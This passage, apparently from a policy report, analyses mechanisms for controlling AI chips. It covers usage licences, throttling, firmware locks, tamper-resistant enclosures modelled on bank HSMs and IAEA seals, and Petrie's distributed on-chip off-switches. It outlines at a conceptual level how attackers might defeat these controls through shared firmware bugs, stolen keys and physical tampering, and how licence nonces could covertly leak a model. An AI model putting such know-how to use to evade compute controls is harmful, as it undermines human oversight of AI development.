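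### Slowing a chip, unlocking a feature, blocking a start

RAND's scheme has the same basic parts, which O'Gara and colleagues describe as a licence, a meter and a throttling action. The meter could count arithmetic operations, energy, data moved to memory or data sent to other chips instead of cycles, and each choice would affect a different activity. Metering the links between chips, for example, would mostly affect work spread over many chips. According to Ansari, the H100 already has counters for most of these quantities, and RAND suggests adding logic that keeps each quantity below a maximum set by the licence. Ansari considers this the cheapest way to meter chips but the weakest against a determined holder, because engineers designed the counters for debugging, and firmware can access them.

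When a RAND licence runs out, the chip drops to 1% of its performance instead of halting, so the owner's machine presumably still responds until the licence is renewed. A large holder would keep some useful capacity, since 100,000 unlicensed chips would do the work of 1,000 licensed ones. A training run that takes a month at full speed would take about eight years, which effectively stops it, but a cluster of that size could still run a finished model for some users.

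Intel On Demand shows that hardware licences can work commercially. Customers buy licences for certain functions of Intel's Xeon processors, and firmware activates those functions. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a "pause button" for AI development, cites Intel On Demand as a precedent for licensing compute. It shows how such licensing can operate, but offers little evidence that it would be secure on AI chips, because Xeon customers have less to gain by cheating. The rest of the Xeon works without a licence, so a customer who cheats gains only a feature it could have bought, and risks its relationship with Intel. Defeating the licence on a smuggled AI chip would unlock the whole chip for someone who may have no lawful way to buy one.

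CNAS proposed a dedicated security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would check that the chip's firmware and software were valid and up to date and, where the rules required it, that the chip had a current operating licence. If either check failed, the module would stop the chip from operating. The licence would be a key that the manufacturer or a regulator renewed periodically and could withhold from an owner who had acquired the chip in breach of export controls or refused a legally required check.

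In Petrie's design, a chip that never receives a security fix can keep running the faulty firmware indefinitely. Compulsory updates would close this gap. CNAS suggested introducing its module in stages, beginning with firmware licences on chips exported to places with a high risk of diversion and strengthening the hardware in later generations.

Manufacturers might accept all this because, as Petrie notes, a licensing feature could let them sell to buyers whom export controls would otherwise exclude. RAND had the same bargain in mind. The subtitle of its report, as reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, refers to developing "technical solutions to exempt items" from two categories of export control. In a December 2024 follow-up, CNAS (2024) proposed that the Commerce Department define a set of security features and promise not to apply new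 restrictions to exported hardware that had them.

### How long a licence should last

Consider a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size above which a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report. It uses 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of this. The run then takes

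10²⁶ / (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

If each chip gets a seven-day licence and the regulator changes its mind an hour later, the chips can run for nearly seven more days and complete another 24% of the training run. The regulator's last chance to prevent the run from finishing is the renewal on day 28, when about 97% of the work is already done. With thirty-day licences, a single batch would cover the entire run, and the regulator could not stop it after the first day. Developers also save copies of a model as it trains, so a developer who loses permission in the third week still has a model with most of its training.

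Short licences look better on this count, but they leave less time to fix a breakdown at the regulator. Suppose L is the length of a licence and the owner may collect the next one when b days remain on the current one. If the regulator refuses permission just after issuing a licence, the chip can run for L + b more days. If the regulator's servers fail just before it issues one, the chip has b days left. So:

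- longest time to stop a chip = L + b
- longest outage that does no harm = b

A chip cannot distinguish a licence refused by the regulator from one that failed to arrive because a server broke down. If the regulator wants honest users to be able to keep computing through a two-day outage, dishonest users can also compute for at least two days after being refused a licence, however short the licences are. Shorter licences bring the stopping time closer to that minimum, but they use up the fuses faster. The last column of the table assumes 100 spare bits, one per licence, and no restarts.

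| Licence length | Longest time to stop, no reserve | Longest time to stop, two-day reserve | Fuses run out after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | 3 days | 100 days |
| 7 days | 7 days | 9 days | 1.9 years |
| 30 days | 30 days | 32 days | 8.2 years |

Daily licences would therefore need either a different kind of memory or Petrie's method of fresh requests. With weekly licences, a chip with only 100 spare fuses would run out well within its working life. Monthly licences would avoid this problem but would be too slow to stop the run in this example.

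Without a reserve, even a brief outage could be expensive. If 100,000 chips renewed their licences evenly over a week, one would need a new licence every six seconds, and a ten-minute outage would stop about 100 of them. In a large training run, each chip waits for results from the others, so losing 100 could hold up the rest until the operator swapped in spares. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, halting all 100,000 for a day would waste $4.8 million of computing time. Licensing would also make the regulator's servers an attractive target, since anyone who kept them offline for longer than the reserve could shut down every compliant data centre without physical access to the chips.

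Signing licences is easy. One signature every six seconds is far below what an ordinary server can manage, and even daily licences for two million chips would need only 23 a second. Deciding who should get a licence takes longer. Most renewals would have to be automatic, with people reviewing only the doubtful cases, and a regulator that approves nearly everything automatically may be slow to notice a run it should stop.

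### Which chips could take the update

Petrie lists two features as essential: a start-up check that accepts only genuine, recent firmware, and memory that an attacker can't easily alter. Fresh requests at each start can replace some of the memory. An Nvidia product brief for the H100 describes a separate security device that authenticates the firmware before letting the chip start and prevents older versions from being reinstalled. To block older versions, the device must store the minimum permitted version somewhere safe, so Petrie concludes that the H100 has the essential features. He could not tell how much of this protected memory was free.

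He rates three other features as useful but less important: attestation of the firmware version and of used licences, several independent usage meters that the chip can compare, and some form of tamper evidence. The H100 already has attestation, though its attestation report might need extra fields.

On this basis Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months, a sturdier version six months and deployment about a year, compared with two to four years for a version with new hardware. Both versions could use the same licence format, so a regulator could set up its approval process just once. Nvidia did something arguably harder in 2021 when it restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its gaming chips, because that restriction had to recognise a particular kind of work, while a licence check only has to count usage. But Petrie had no access to the chips' internal designs,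 and nobody has publicly tested his estimate by building such a system. When he made the estimate, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and the start-up Mithril Security had already used the security module of an Intel processor to restrict unauthorised use of an AI model, as Wired (2024) reported. Their method restricts only the use of that model, so the chip can still run anything else.

Adding usage licences to chips already sold depends on their owners. An H100 runs its old firmware until somebody installs the new version and raises the minimum version number, after which the chip rejects the old one. Petrie suggests requiring owners to do this by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future chip purchases. Owners could use an attestation report to prove that they had complied.

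Those incentives might persuade a large cloud company to install the update, but not someone who bought smuggled chips, has no warranty and expects no approval. H100s that have already been smuggled and sold would therefore get the update only if their owners installed it by mistake. Updating older chips that lack a rollback check would be unreliable even with a willing owner, because a later owner could restore the old firmware.

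New chips are more promising. The manufacturer can load the licensing firmware and raise the minimum firmware version before the chip leaves the factory, so a chip smuggled afterwards still has the lock. This helps only if other suppliers do the same. Rohlf (2024), a security researcher, points out that a buyer will choose chips without the mechanism if it can get ones that perform well enough, and that China had signalled plans to begin more than 18 semiconductor projects that year.

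The manufacturer must agree to any such scheme, since only it can sign firmware that the chip will accept. Nvidia has been hostile to the idea, arguing in August 2025 that there was no such thing as a "good" secret back door, only dangerous vulnerabilities (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). The word "secret" doesn't fit these proposals, whose licence checks would be public knowledge, and CNAS says its scheme needs neither back doors nor secret monitoring of users. Nvidia's worry about vulnerabilities is harder to dismiss, because an intruder might misuse any code that can halt a chip.

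### The weakness of a single checking point

A firmware licence relies on one piece of code that checks whether the chip may run. An attacker who can make that check pass doesn't need to forge a signature or find a key. Rohlf distinguishes two kinds of attack by how their cost grows with the number of chips. If defeating each chip means extracting a unique secret with custom equipment, defeating a thousand costs roughly a thousand times as much as defeating one. But if all the chips share a bug that lets an attacker run their own code, finding it once is enough to defeat them all.

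Rohlf expects a state to find errors in the firmware, which it could do by extracting and studying the code or by breaking into the computers of the engineers who wrote it. CNAS cites Apple's Secure Enclave, the protected processor in iPhones, as an encouraging example because it has largely held up against attack. Rohlf replies that an adversary would invest far more in escaping export controls than anyone invests in unlocking a phone.

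Flaws in the firmware would also be awkward to repair. The manufacturer can publish a corrected version, but the people exploiting the flaw won't install it. Petrie acknowledges that a single faulty release would remain usable indefinitely on chips last updated before the fix. A stolen key would be just as bad. A thief with the regulator's private key could write licences for any chip, and one with the manufacturer's could sign firmware that leaves out the licence check. Petrie would reduce the risk from a stolen regulator's key by requiring several regulators to sign each licence.

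Physical attacks scale less well. An owner might interfere with the wires that feed the meter, find a way to compute that avoids the usage check, or disable the part that halts the chip. Petrie proposes comparing several meters and discarding the remaining allowance if they disagree, and tying the check to operations that the chip must perform often. He argues that such attacks might need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. His later paper, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, concedes that sophisticated physical attacks could target single points of failure in the firmware design, and proposes spreading the licence checks through the circuit instead.

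Supporters of firmware controls mostly accept that some users will get around them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends chips that disable themselves when a licence expires, and describes the purpose as reducing the expected number of working smuggled chips, alongside ordinary export controls. This is a reasonable standard for attacks that unlock one chip at a time. It is less reassuring if the chips share a programming error, which could let attackers unlock almost all of them within a week. A regulator might do better to assume that the controls will fail at some point and continue inspections so that it can detect the failure.

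### Whether software would do

Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the RAND report, argues in *Considerations and Limitations for AI Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* that software may achieve many of the same ends. This is plainly right in the cloud, where the operator already meters its customers and can close their accounts, and where customers have no physical access to the machines. Software is also cheaper and easier to change, as Rohlf notes, and nobody has to wait years for new chips.

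Software alone works when the operator cooperates with the regulator, but an owner who wants to evade the rule can delete it. Fleet Intelligence has this limitation, since a customer can uninstall the agent. Petrie's licence check is also software, but the chip won't start without it, and the owner can't readily change the keys and fuses that enforce this. The hardware therefore serves mainly to make the code hard to remove.

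How much hardware protection is justified therefore depends on who has the chips. A reporting rule and ordinary software are probably enough for a US cloud company with a reputation to protect and a compliance department, and a firmware licence doesn't seem worth the risk of accidentally halting its business. But software alone offers almost no protection when chips are sold to a little-known distributor in a country with a smuggling problem, so even an imperfect firmware lock would be an improvement.

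### A proposed US licence to operate

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist who has designed chips, wants to make licences compulsory. In 2025 he told Reuters that he was planning a bill that would direct regulators to write rules for tracking exported chips and for preventing them from booting if they were not properly licensed under export controls. The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsors, covers tracking. As introduced in 2025, it would not mandate kill switches, according to Export Compliance Daily.

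Foster returned to the second part in November 2026, when he told MIT Technology Review that he intends to introduce stricter legislation in the new year requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs (AI chips such as the H100), according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He also said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement the Chip Security Act's tracking measures. They put nothing in writing, and the remark was about tracking, so it is not evidence that Nvidia thinks licensing is practical.

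Under Foster's plan, a chip could not connect until its licence had been verified. If that means connecting to a network, the law would not stop a smuggled cluster from training models with no outside connection, which is the case offline licensing was designed for. To prevent that, the chip would have to check the licence every time it starts and again whenever the allowance runs out. The bill would also have to specify how long a licence lasts and whether the duty covers chips already sold. If it covers only new chips, the H100s already in service would keep running without a licence until they wear out.

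## What tamper resistance has required: security modules, nuclear seals and today's AI chips

Usage licences and location checks depend on keys and circuits inside a chip whose owner may want to attack them. Banks and nuclear inspectors have dealt with similar problems for decades. Banks keep their most valuable keys in small sealed computers that erase the keys when someone breaks in. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses seals and cameras, which can't prevent tampering but let inspectors detect it. Today's AI servers have neither kind of protection to a comparable standard.

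### Sealed computers for bank keys

A hardware security module (HSM) is a small computer that stores cryptographic keys and uses them without releasing them. Banks use HSMs to process the PINs that customers type into cash machines. Ross Anderson, a security researcher, traces the idea to the 1970s in his textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance*. Banks chose separate hardware because they did not trust ordinary operating systems to protect PINs, particularly from bank staff.

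In early hardware security modules, opening the lid cut the power to the memory that held the keys. The hardest opponent to guard against was the maintenance engineer, who had a legitimate reason to open the lid. Banks split the master key between two or three people so that nobody could take it alone, but managers often gave all the parts to the engineer to save trouble. By about 2000, the better products kept the batteries and other serviceable parts outside a sealed core, so nobody needed to open it.

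One of the best-documented HSMs is the IBM 4758, a plug-in card that went on sale in August 1997. Smith and Weingart (1999), in *Building a high-performance, programmable secure coprocessor*, describe its protection:

1. Several layers of flexible sheet, each carrying a grid of fine conductors, surround the electronics like gift wrap. A circuit monitors the grid for breaks, short circuits and changes in conductivity.
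2. A solid potting material encases the sheets. The conductors are non-metallic and chemically similar to it, so an intruder has trouble finding them or cutting through without damaging them. A thin cable leaves between the folds of the sheets, so there is no opening for a connector.
3. The keys are in memory that loses its contents without power. When the card is unplugged, a small battery supplies both the memory and the sensors, so the protection also works in a warehouse or a delivery van.
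4. If the circuit detects an intrusion, it connects the memory's power line to ground, which erases the keys, and stops the processor.

Hardware does all of this because software would react too slowly and unreliably, as Dyer, Lindemann, Perez and colleagues (2001) explain in *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor*. The card also stores programs and larger files in flash memory, which it might not have enough power to erase in an emergency. It can encrypt sensitive files there with a key held in the erasable memory, so that destroying the key makes them unreadable.

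### Abnormal voltage and temperature

An attacker might try to prevent the erasure, or make the card malfunction, by changing its temperature or power supply. A chilled memory chip, for example, can retain data after losing power. The 4758 therefore monitors temperature, voltage and ionising radiation as well as the grid. According to Weingart (1999), *4758 PCI Cryptographic Adapter/Secure Processor*, the card only resets under some conditions but treats more extreme ones as tampering.

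A successor, the 4770, works in the same way. In its security policy, IBM (2023) gives these thresholds:

| | Card stops until conditions are normal | Card erases its keys permanently |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | below 0°C or above 83°C | below −38°C or above 90°C |
| 5-volt supply | below 4.76 V or above 5.89 V | above 6.28 V |
| Battery | – | below 2.4 V or above 4.2 V |

A 4770 that has erased its keys never works again, because it cannot start without them. A flat battery therefore disables the card permanently, just as an intruder does. Ordinary air freight can do the same, since aircraft holds get as cold as −40°C, according to *Tamper Resistance*. Anderson's team bought HSMs on eBay and found that they no longer worked when they arrived.

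IBM looked for a way to restore such cards. Smith and Weingart explain that once the secrets are gone, nothing reliably distinguishes an untampered card from one that an attacker has opened, altered and reassembled. Their design let a trusted authority restore a card and mark its new certificate accordingly, but the product's support team decided not to offer this.

Between 2000 and 2005 Anderson and his students put a lot of effort into attacking the 4758 but never worked out how to defeat its physical protection. They did find that the banking software most customers ran on it could leak keys and PINs in response to permitted commands. A sealed licence circuit in an AI chip could fail the same way if its designers made a mistake in the commands it accepts.

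A university group has fewer resources than a state, so its failure to break the hardware is only modest reassurance that a state would also fail. Smith and Weingart expected the race between defenders and attackers to continue.

### The four levels of FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for devices and software that handle cryptographic keys. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST, publishes it, and it covers eleven areas, including software, self-tests and physical security. The detailed requirements are in an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790. AMD's *Physical Security* (2024), part of a chip maker's guide, summarises what each level requires physically:

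| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components with a standard protective coating |
| 2 | Tampering leaves visible evidence, and the casing hides the internal workings |
| 3 | A strong enclosure erases unprotected keys when someone tampers with a cover or door, and its openings resist probing. The device either detects abnormal conditions, such as extreme voltage or temperature, or passes rigorous tests under them |
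| 4 | Detection and erasure cover the entire enclosure. The device must detect abnormal conditions and resist deliberately induced faults |

The rules on who may operate the device also get stricter. According to Corsec's *FIPS 140-3*, level 2 requires the device to check the operator's role, and level 3 requires it to check the operator's individual identity.

The 4758 earned the world's first level 4 certificate in 1998, under an earlier version of the standard. Anderson describes a huge gap between levels 3 and 4 in the earlier versions, and says experts often found level 3 devices easy to attack. The current version narrows the gap a little by adding the requirement about abnormal conditions to level 3. A rule for AI chips that required "FIPS certification" would mean little unless it named the level.

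Certification is also slow. FIPS 140-3 took effect in September 2019, and NIST set 21 September 2026 as the date for retiring the remaining certificates under its predecessor. The 4770's level 4 certificate had that expiry date, according to NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023). NIST's *Modules In Process List* shows two versions of the card still under review for the new standard on 30 November 2026. The expiry doesn't make the card any weaker, but Nvidia releases a new generation of AI chips every year or two. If each needed a new level 4 certificate before sale, some might be outdated by the time they got it.

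### Seals, cameras and inspectors

IBM's engineers decided against relying on tamper evidence because it works only if someone competent examines the device. Smith and Weingart pointed out that a buyer rarely has the skill and may be the attacker, while a manufacturer may not want the liability for missing something. They also feared that a skilled attacker could reassemble a device well enough to fool trained analysts. The IAEA is better placed to use tamper evidence because it employs inspectors to look for interference and can bring its equipment back for examination.

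The IAEA's traditional seal is a pair of metal caps that lock together over the ends of a wire. An inspector threads the wire through the closure of, for example, a container of nuclear material, so that opening the container means cutting the wire or forcing the caps. The IAEA records unique markings inside the caps before it issues the seal. At a later visit, an inspector replaces the seal and takes the old one back for comparison with the record. Other seals use a loop of optical fibre. For one type, the inspector photographs the pattern of light from the fibres and checks it on the spot. An electronic type sends pulses of light round the loop and logs the time of every opening.

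The cameras cover places where nuclear material could move, such as spent-fuel ponds. They take pictures at set intervals, run on batteries if the mains fails, and have housings that reveal attempts to open them. Each camera signs its images, much as an AI chip signs an attestation report, so that nobody can alter them undetected on the way to the IAEA. Some sites transmit their data to the agency, while at others the camera stores its pictures until an inspector collects them.

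A forklift driver can break a seal by accident, so a broken seal doesn't prove that anyone has taken anything. When a seal is broken, inspectors have to measure the material again and compare it with the operator's accounts. An intact seal saves them most of that work. Ansari notes that the IAEA also uses environmental sampling and satellite imagery, so it does not depend on any single device.

#### Iran's removal of cameras

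Iran accepted some of the IAEA's cameras only under its 2015 nuclear deal with world powers. In February 2021 it stopped giving the agency access to their recordings. In June 2022 the IAEA's board criticised Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites, and Iran removed 27 cameras. About 40 others stayed in place under a separate safeguards agreement.

Iran told the IAEA about the removal, so the agency knew immediately but could not prevent it. Some of the cameras had covered workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The agency later reported that it had lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had produced. Iran allowed it to reinstall some cameras in 2023, but these could not show what had happened while the cameras were gone.

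If a government disconnected the monitoring in its data centres, inspectors would have a similar gap in their knowledge and less to examine afterwards. Nuclear inspectors can count the centrifuges they find, whereas a model trained during the gap is a file that can be copied onto a few disks.

### Seven requirements, and how AI servers compare

HSMs and IAEA equipment depend on the same seven things, though they achieve them differently. An ordinary AI server provides only some of them:

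| Requirement | Bank HSM | IAEA seals and cameras | AI server today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected boundary | Sensor grid around the electronics | Sealed containers and camera housings | Case that technicians open for repairs |
| Unique secrets | Keys generated inside each card | Markings in each seal, keys in each camera | Keys fused into each chip |
| Sensing without mains power | Battery runs the sensors | Metal seals need no power; cameras have batteries | At most a switch that detects an open lid |
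| Defined response | Erases keys and stops | Inspectors investigate and report | Usually a log entry, if anything |
| Trusted supply chain | Maker arms each card in the factory | IAEA checks its seals before and after use | Trust in the chip designer, factory and server assembler |
| Inspection | Owner's choice | Essential | Visits to some exported chips |
| Tolerable false alarms | One can destroy a card | One costs an extra inspection | Unknown |

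Banks also want their HSMs to work, an advantage the table leaves out. A bank replaces the batteries and keeps strangers out of the computer room because the HSM protects its own keys. The owner of a licensed AI chip may gain from defeating the protection, and also controls the room, the power and the cooling.

Satellite television is a closer precedent because viewers stood to gain from breaking the decoder cards they held. These cards often shared one secret key, so pirates who broke one card could make many counterfeits. *Tamper Resistance* contrasts this with bank cards, where breaking one exposes only one account. Satellite operators could replace a compromised card cheaply and fairly quickly, which isn't true of AI chips.

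#### Secrets, and attackers with physical access

Unique secrets are the requirement that AI chips meet best, since each H100 already has its own keys. But the cryptographic methods built into such hardware may be hard to change, and Ansari warns that if one becomes insecure, the hardware needs replacing. The 4758 could generate a new key pair, sign the new public key with the old private one, and switch to a different cryptographic system. Chips expected to stay in service until large quantum computers arrive would also benefit from being able to switch.

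Secrets are harder to protect from someone with physical access to the machine. In 2025 researchers with such access defeated the confidential-computing protections of current Intel and AMD server processors, and showed that their attacks could also undermine trust in the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips. The chipmakers promise to protect data from other software on the machine, including software the data centre's operator controls, but they exclude at least the more sophisticated physical attacks.

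That promise suits a cloud customer who worries about a curious administrator. It offers much less assurance about a smuggled chip, because the smuggler can take the server apart. Ansari writes that the gap between today's attestation and attestation that could resist a state with physical access is "substantial but is narrowing". The 2025 results are good evidence that it is still substantial. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against such attackers among open challenges.

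#### Size, cabling and heat

IBM had to wrap only one card, whereas a current Nvidia rack holds 72 AI chips, weighs more than a tonne and contains thousands of cables. If the rack is 2.2 metres tall, 0.6 metres wide and 1.1 metres deep, its surface is about nine square metres, all of which would need sensors. Power lines, network fibres and cooling pipes would also have to pass through the sensor layer, while IBM let only a thin flexible cable through its wrapping.

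A boundary around each chip would be much smaller, and some proposed enclosures take this approach. The cables between chips would then be outside the boundary, so the chips would need very fast encryption for everything they exchange.

Heat limits either approach. Dyer and colleagues found that the 4758's sealed package made heat hard to remove, which limited how fast the components inside could run. Its first processor, a 66-megahertz Intel 486, used a few watts, while an H100 can draw 700. That much heat has to leave through a metal plate cooled by air or liquid, and the plate would have to be part of the protected boundary. The sensors would then have to trigger when someone removes the plate to reach the chip, but not when a technician replaces a leaking pipe.

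#### Repairs, batteries and false alarms

At the supercomputing centre mentioned earlier, staff replaced about 0.45% of the Nvidia chips each year. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would need about 450 replacements a year, more than one a day. If each chip had its own sealed enclosure, the operator could swap the whole unit and register the new one. If the boundary were around each 72-chip rack instead, chip failures alone would require opening each rack about once every three years (72 × 0.45% = 0.32 times a year), and faulty cables, fans and power supplies would require more openings. Each repair would raise the same problem the banks had with the maintenance engineer. An inspector could attend and reseal the rack, as the IAEA does with containers, but one large cluster might need an inspector on site every day.

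Batteries would add more work. If each of 100,000 enclosures had one that lasted five years, staff would have to replace 20,000 a year, or about 55 a day. Under the 4770's rules, missing one replacement would permanently disable a chip. A metal seal needs no power, but inspectors learn nothing from it until their next visit.

An AI chip also has to respond to tampering differently from an HSM. An HSM erases its keys because they are what a thief wants. Dyer and colleagues note that a 4758 damaged by tampering might still run its software, although it could no longer prove its identity. An AI chip in that condition would still be useful to a smuggler, because it could train models. Tampering therefore has to erase a key that the chip needs to compute, like the 4770's start-up key.

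Permanent shutdown makes false alarms expensive. Suppose one chip in a thousand has a false alarm each year and a chip costs $30,000. A cluster of 100,000 chips would lose 100 a year, worth $3 million, in addition to the 450 that fail anyway. That may be bearable for a company with $3 billion of chips. But if the boundary surrounds a whole rack and an alarm disables everything inside, one false alarm would destroy 72 chips worth more than $2 million and interrupt any training run using them.

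Less sensitive sensors raise fewer false alarms but miss more real attacks. IBM's two sets of thresholds are a sensible compromise for heat and voltage, since a brief fault only pauses the card. A break in the sensor grid is harder to treat leniently, because waiting may leave too little time to erase the keys. A bank that buys an HSM accepts the risk of false alarms for its own benefit, but owners of AI chips would be accepting it for someone else's and would probably demand compensation for chips destroyed by mistake.

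#### Supply chain and inspection

Each 4758 generates its own private key inside the sealed card at the end of manufacture, and the factory then certifies the matching public key. Smith and Weingart acknowledge that customers still have to trust IBM to some extent. A suspicious customer can open a few cards to check whether they contain what IBM advertises, then have the others generate new keys.

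Opening samples of AI chips would cost more. If someone had altered 1% of a shipment, inspectors would have to destroy about 300 chips, worth $9 million at $30,000 each, for a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the weakness were in the design, every chip would contain it, but inspectors would have to recognise it among 80 billion transistors. Companies other than the chip's designer are also involved. AMD, for example, leaves the enclosure and coatings to whoever builds the finished equipment.

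Ansari describes a proposed scheme of AI audits whose strictest level, which its designers do not consider feasible yet, includes short-notice visits and destructive testing of hardware samples. Ordinary inspections are possible now, and seals on rack doors and cameras in the aisles would not require new chips. The seals and cameras would show when someone had opened a rack, and inspectors could then check whether the chips inside still gave the right signatures. As in Iran, this monitoring would last only as long as the host government allowed it, and the chips would keep running if the monitoring stopped.

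## An off-switch built into the chip thousands of times

A firmware licence depends on a single check, so an attacker who gets past it unlocks the whole chip. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, published in September 2025, Petrie proposes spreading thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, through the processor. Each block checks for its own licence and controls a small operation that the chip needs to work. The blocks exist only as a design so far.

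### How one block works

Each block is a dead man's switch that works independently of the others:

1. When the chip powers on, the block has a usage allowance of zero, so it blocks the operation it controls.
2. The block generates a random nonce of 128 bits. A small controller on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks, and the owner sends them to the authorizer.
3. If the authorizer approves, it signs a licence for each nonce with its private key, and the owner feeds the licences back into the chip.
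4. The block checks that the licence is for its own nonce and that the signature matches the authorizer's public key. If so, it adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. The allowance falls by one each time the block performs its operation. At zero the block stops until another valid licence arrives.

Petrie's simplest example of such an operation is routing. The block reads the first bit of a data packet's address and sends the packet left for a 0 or right for a 1. Other blocks could control additions. If some blocks stop, the chip produces wrong results, and the errors spread because each step of an AI computation uses the results of earlier ones.

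The factory prints the public key into the chip's wiring, so nobody can replace it. The private key stays with the authorizer, so an attacker who photographed every transistor in a block would find nothing that helped to forge a licence. The controller that carries nonces and licences needs little protection, since someone who tampered with it could lose or garble licences but could not create valid ones.

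Each licence is issued for a nonce that the block has just generated, so owners cannot stockpile licences as they could in Petrie's firmware design. As in that design, a chip that loses power loses its allowance, and it cannot restart until the authorizer has signed a new licence for every block.

### Why numbers favour the defender

Petrie's design forces an attacker to defeat one block after another without damaging the working circuits beside them. This reverses the situation in most computer security, where the defender has to stop every attack because one success is enough for the attacker.

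Suppose a laboratory can edit a block with an ion beam so that it no longer needs a licence, and 99.9% of its edits leave the neighbouring circuits intact. If a chip has 10,000 such blocks, the chance of editing them all without damaging the chip is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 22,000. At one edit a minute, each chip would take a week, and 10,000 chips would take one machine 190 years. Petrie adds that the circuits in current AI chips are smaller than most common ion-beam tools can resolve.

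An attacker may not need a perfect chip, though. Petrie writes in one place that the attacker must bypass every block and in another that disabling most of them would be enough. The difference matters because manufacturers already sell chips with some faulty cores switched off, and software works around the gaps. If an attacker could confine a model to the unlocked parts of a chip, they might be able to tolerate a few hundred failed bypasses. Petrie recommends auditing the layout to confirm that every path through the chip passes through several blocks.

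Having many blocks also does not protect against a mistake they all share, such as a logical error that makes them accept forged licences.

### Size, repeated nonces and the authorizer's workload

Most of a block is the circuit that checks signatures. Engineers have published a compact one with fewer than 9,000 logic gates, which at four transistors per gate comes to about 36,000 transistors. The random number generator can add as few as 70. Petrie rounds the total to 40,000, so 10,000 blocks would take up

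40,000 × 10,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

of the transistors in an H100.

Ansari considers 40,000 transistors per block tight once designers add protection against voltage jolts and against leaking secrets through power use. These protections take up a good deal of space in bank cards. Protection against leaks matters less here, because the blocks hold no secrets. But even if the protections made each block four times as large, 10,000 blocks would still need only 2% of the chip's transistors. Placing the blocks is probably harder than finding room for them. Petrie acknowledges that they could complicate the design stage in which engineers arrange circuits so that every signal arrives on time.

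Repeating the off-switch thousands of times on a chip makes it harder for attackers to defeat, but also makes an honest owner's chip more likely to develop a fault. If one block in a million failed each year, 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would develop a fault each year. That is more than twice the rate at which the supercomputing centre mentioned earlier replaced its Nvidia chips for any reason. Petrie expects ordinary chip-testing methods to keep such failures rare, but they would have to be extremely effective.

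#### Could a nonce repeat?

An old licence would work again if any block ever generated the same nonce. Petrie estimates the risk by assuming 1,000 blocks per chip, a million chips and two licences per block per day for five years. The number of past licences would then be

1,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 × 365 × 5 = 3.65 × 10¹²

A 128-bit nonce has 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible values, so a new one has a chance of about 10⁻²⁶ of matching a past licence. The paper gives 36 × 10¹² past licences and a chance of 10⁻²⁵, which would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip. The error doesn't change the conclusion. Even with the larger number of licences, if ten billion blocks each generated a nonce every second for a year, the chance of a single match would be about one in 30 million. These estimates assume that the nonces are random. Petrie would combine several sources of randomness in case an attacker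 biases one.

#### Billions of licences

Giving each block its own nonce means the authorizer must produce many more signatures. Daily firmware licences for two million chips need 23 signatures a second. With 10,000 blocks per chip, they would need about 230,000 a second, which would take a sizeable signing centre instead of one server.

The nonces also have to be sent out of the data centre. Petrie puts the output at about 10 kilobytes per chip and notes that this may raise fears of leaks, especially in air-gapped data centres. At 16 bytes per nonce, his figure fits a chip with several hundred blocks, while 10,000 blocks would send out 160 kilobytes. A cluster of 100,000 such chips that renewed twice a day would export 32 gigabytes of apparently random numbers daily. If someone had secretly designed the blocks to send encrypted pieces of the owner's model instead, the blocks could leak a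 one-terabyte model in about a month. The owner could not detect this from the data and would have to trust the audit of the chip.

### Blocks that fail in different ways

Petrie suggests building several kinds of block into each chip so that one mistake doesn't compromise them all. An attacker would then have to find a separate weakness in each kind.

Random number generators are hard to verify, and someone may have weakened one on purpose. A block can avoid needing one by combining its unique ID with a count of the licences it has used. It records each licence in an antifuse, a connection that the chip can make once and never undo. Five years of daily licences would use 1,825 antifuses, and Petrie allows for 2,000. But writing an antifuse requires a higher voltage, and an attacker might be able to interfere with that supply.

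**Without public-key cryptography.** In case a large quantum computer breaks the public-key scheme, some blocks could share a 256-bit secret key with the authorizer and check licences with AES, a standard cipher that is much less vulnerable to quantum computers. The chip would then hold secrets worth extracting, so Petrie would give each block a different key, and extracting one would unlock only that block. The authorizer would need a copy of every key. If a million chips each had 1,000 such blocks, the keys would take up 32 gigabytes, which a thief could copy onto a memory stick.

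The last variant uses no cryptography, to guard against undiscovered flaws in the ciphers or the circuits that run them. In a trusted facility, the manufacturer writes 10,000 random bits into the block and gives the authorizer a copy. The block's nonce specifies 50 positions, and a valid licence must contain the bits at those positions. Each licence reveals up to 50 bits to the owner, so Petrie would issue these licences monthly and allows for about 100 of them over five years. By then the owner may have seen half the bits and would have to guess the other 25 or so in a new request. That takes roughly 2²⁵ attempts, or a little over a year if the block forces a one-second wait each time, and success would gain only one month's licence. Having more blocks would not lengthen the wait, because an owner could attack them all at once.

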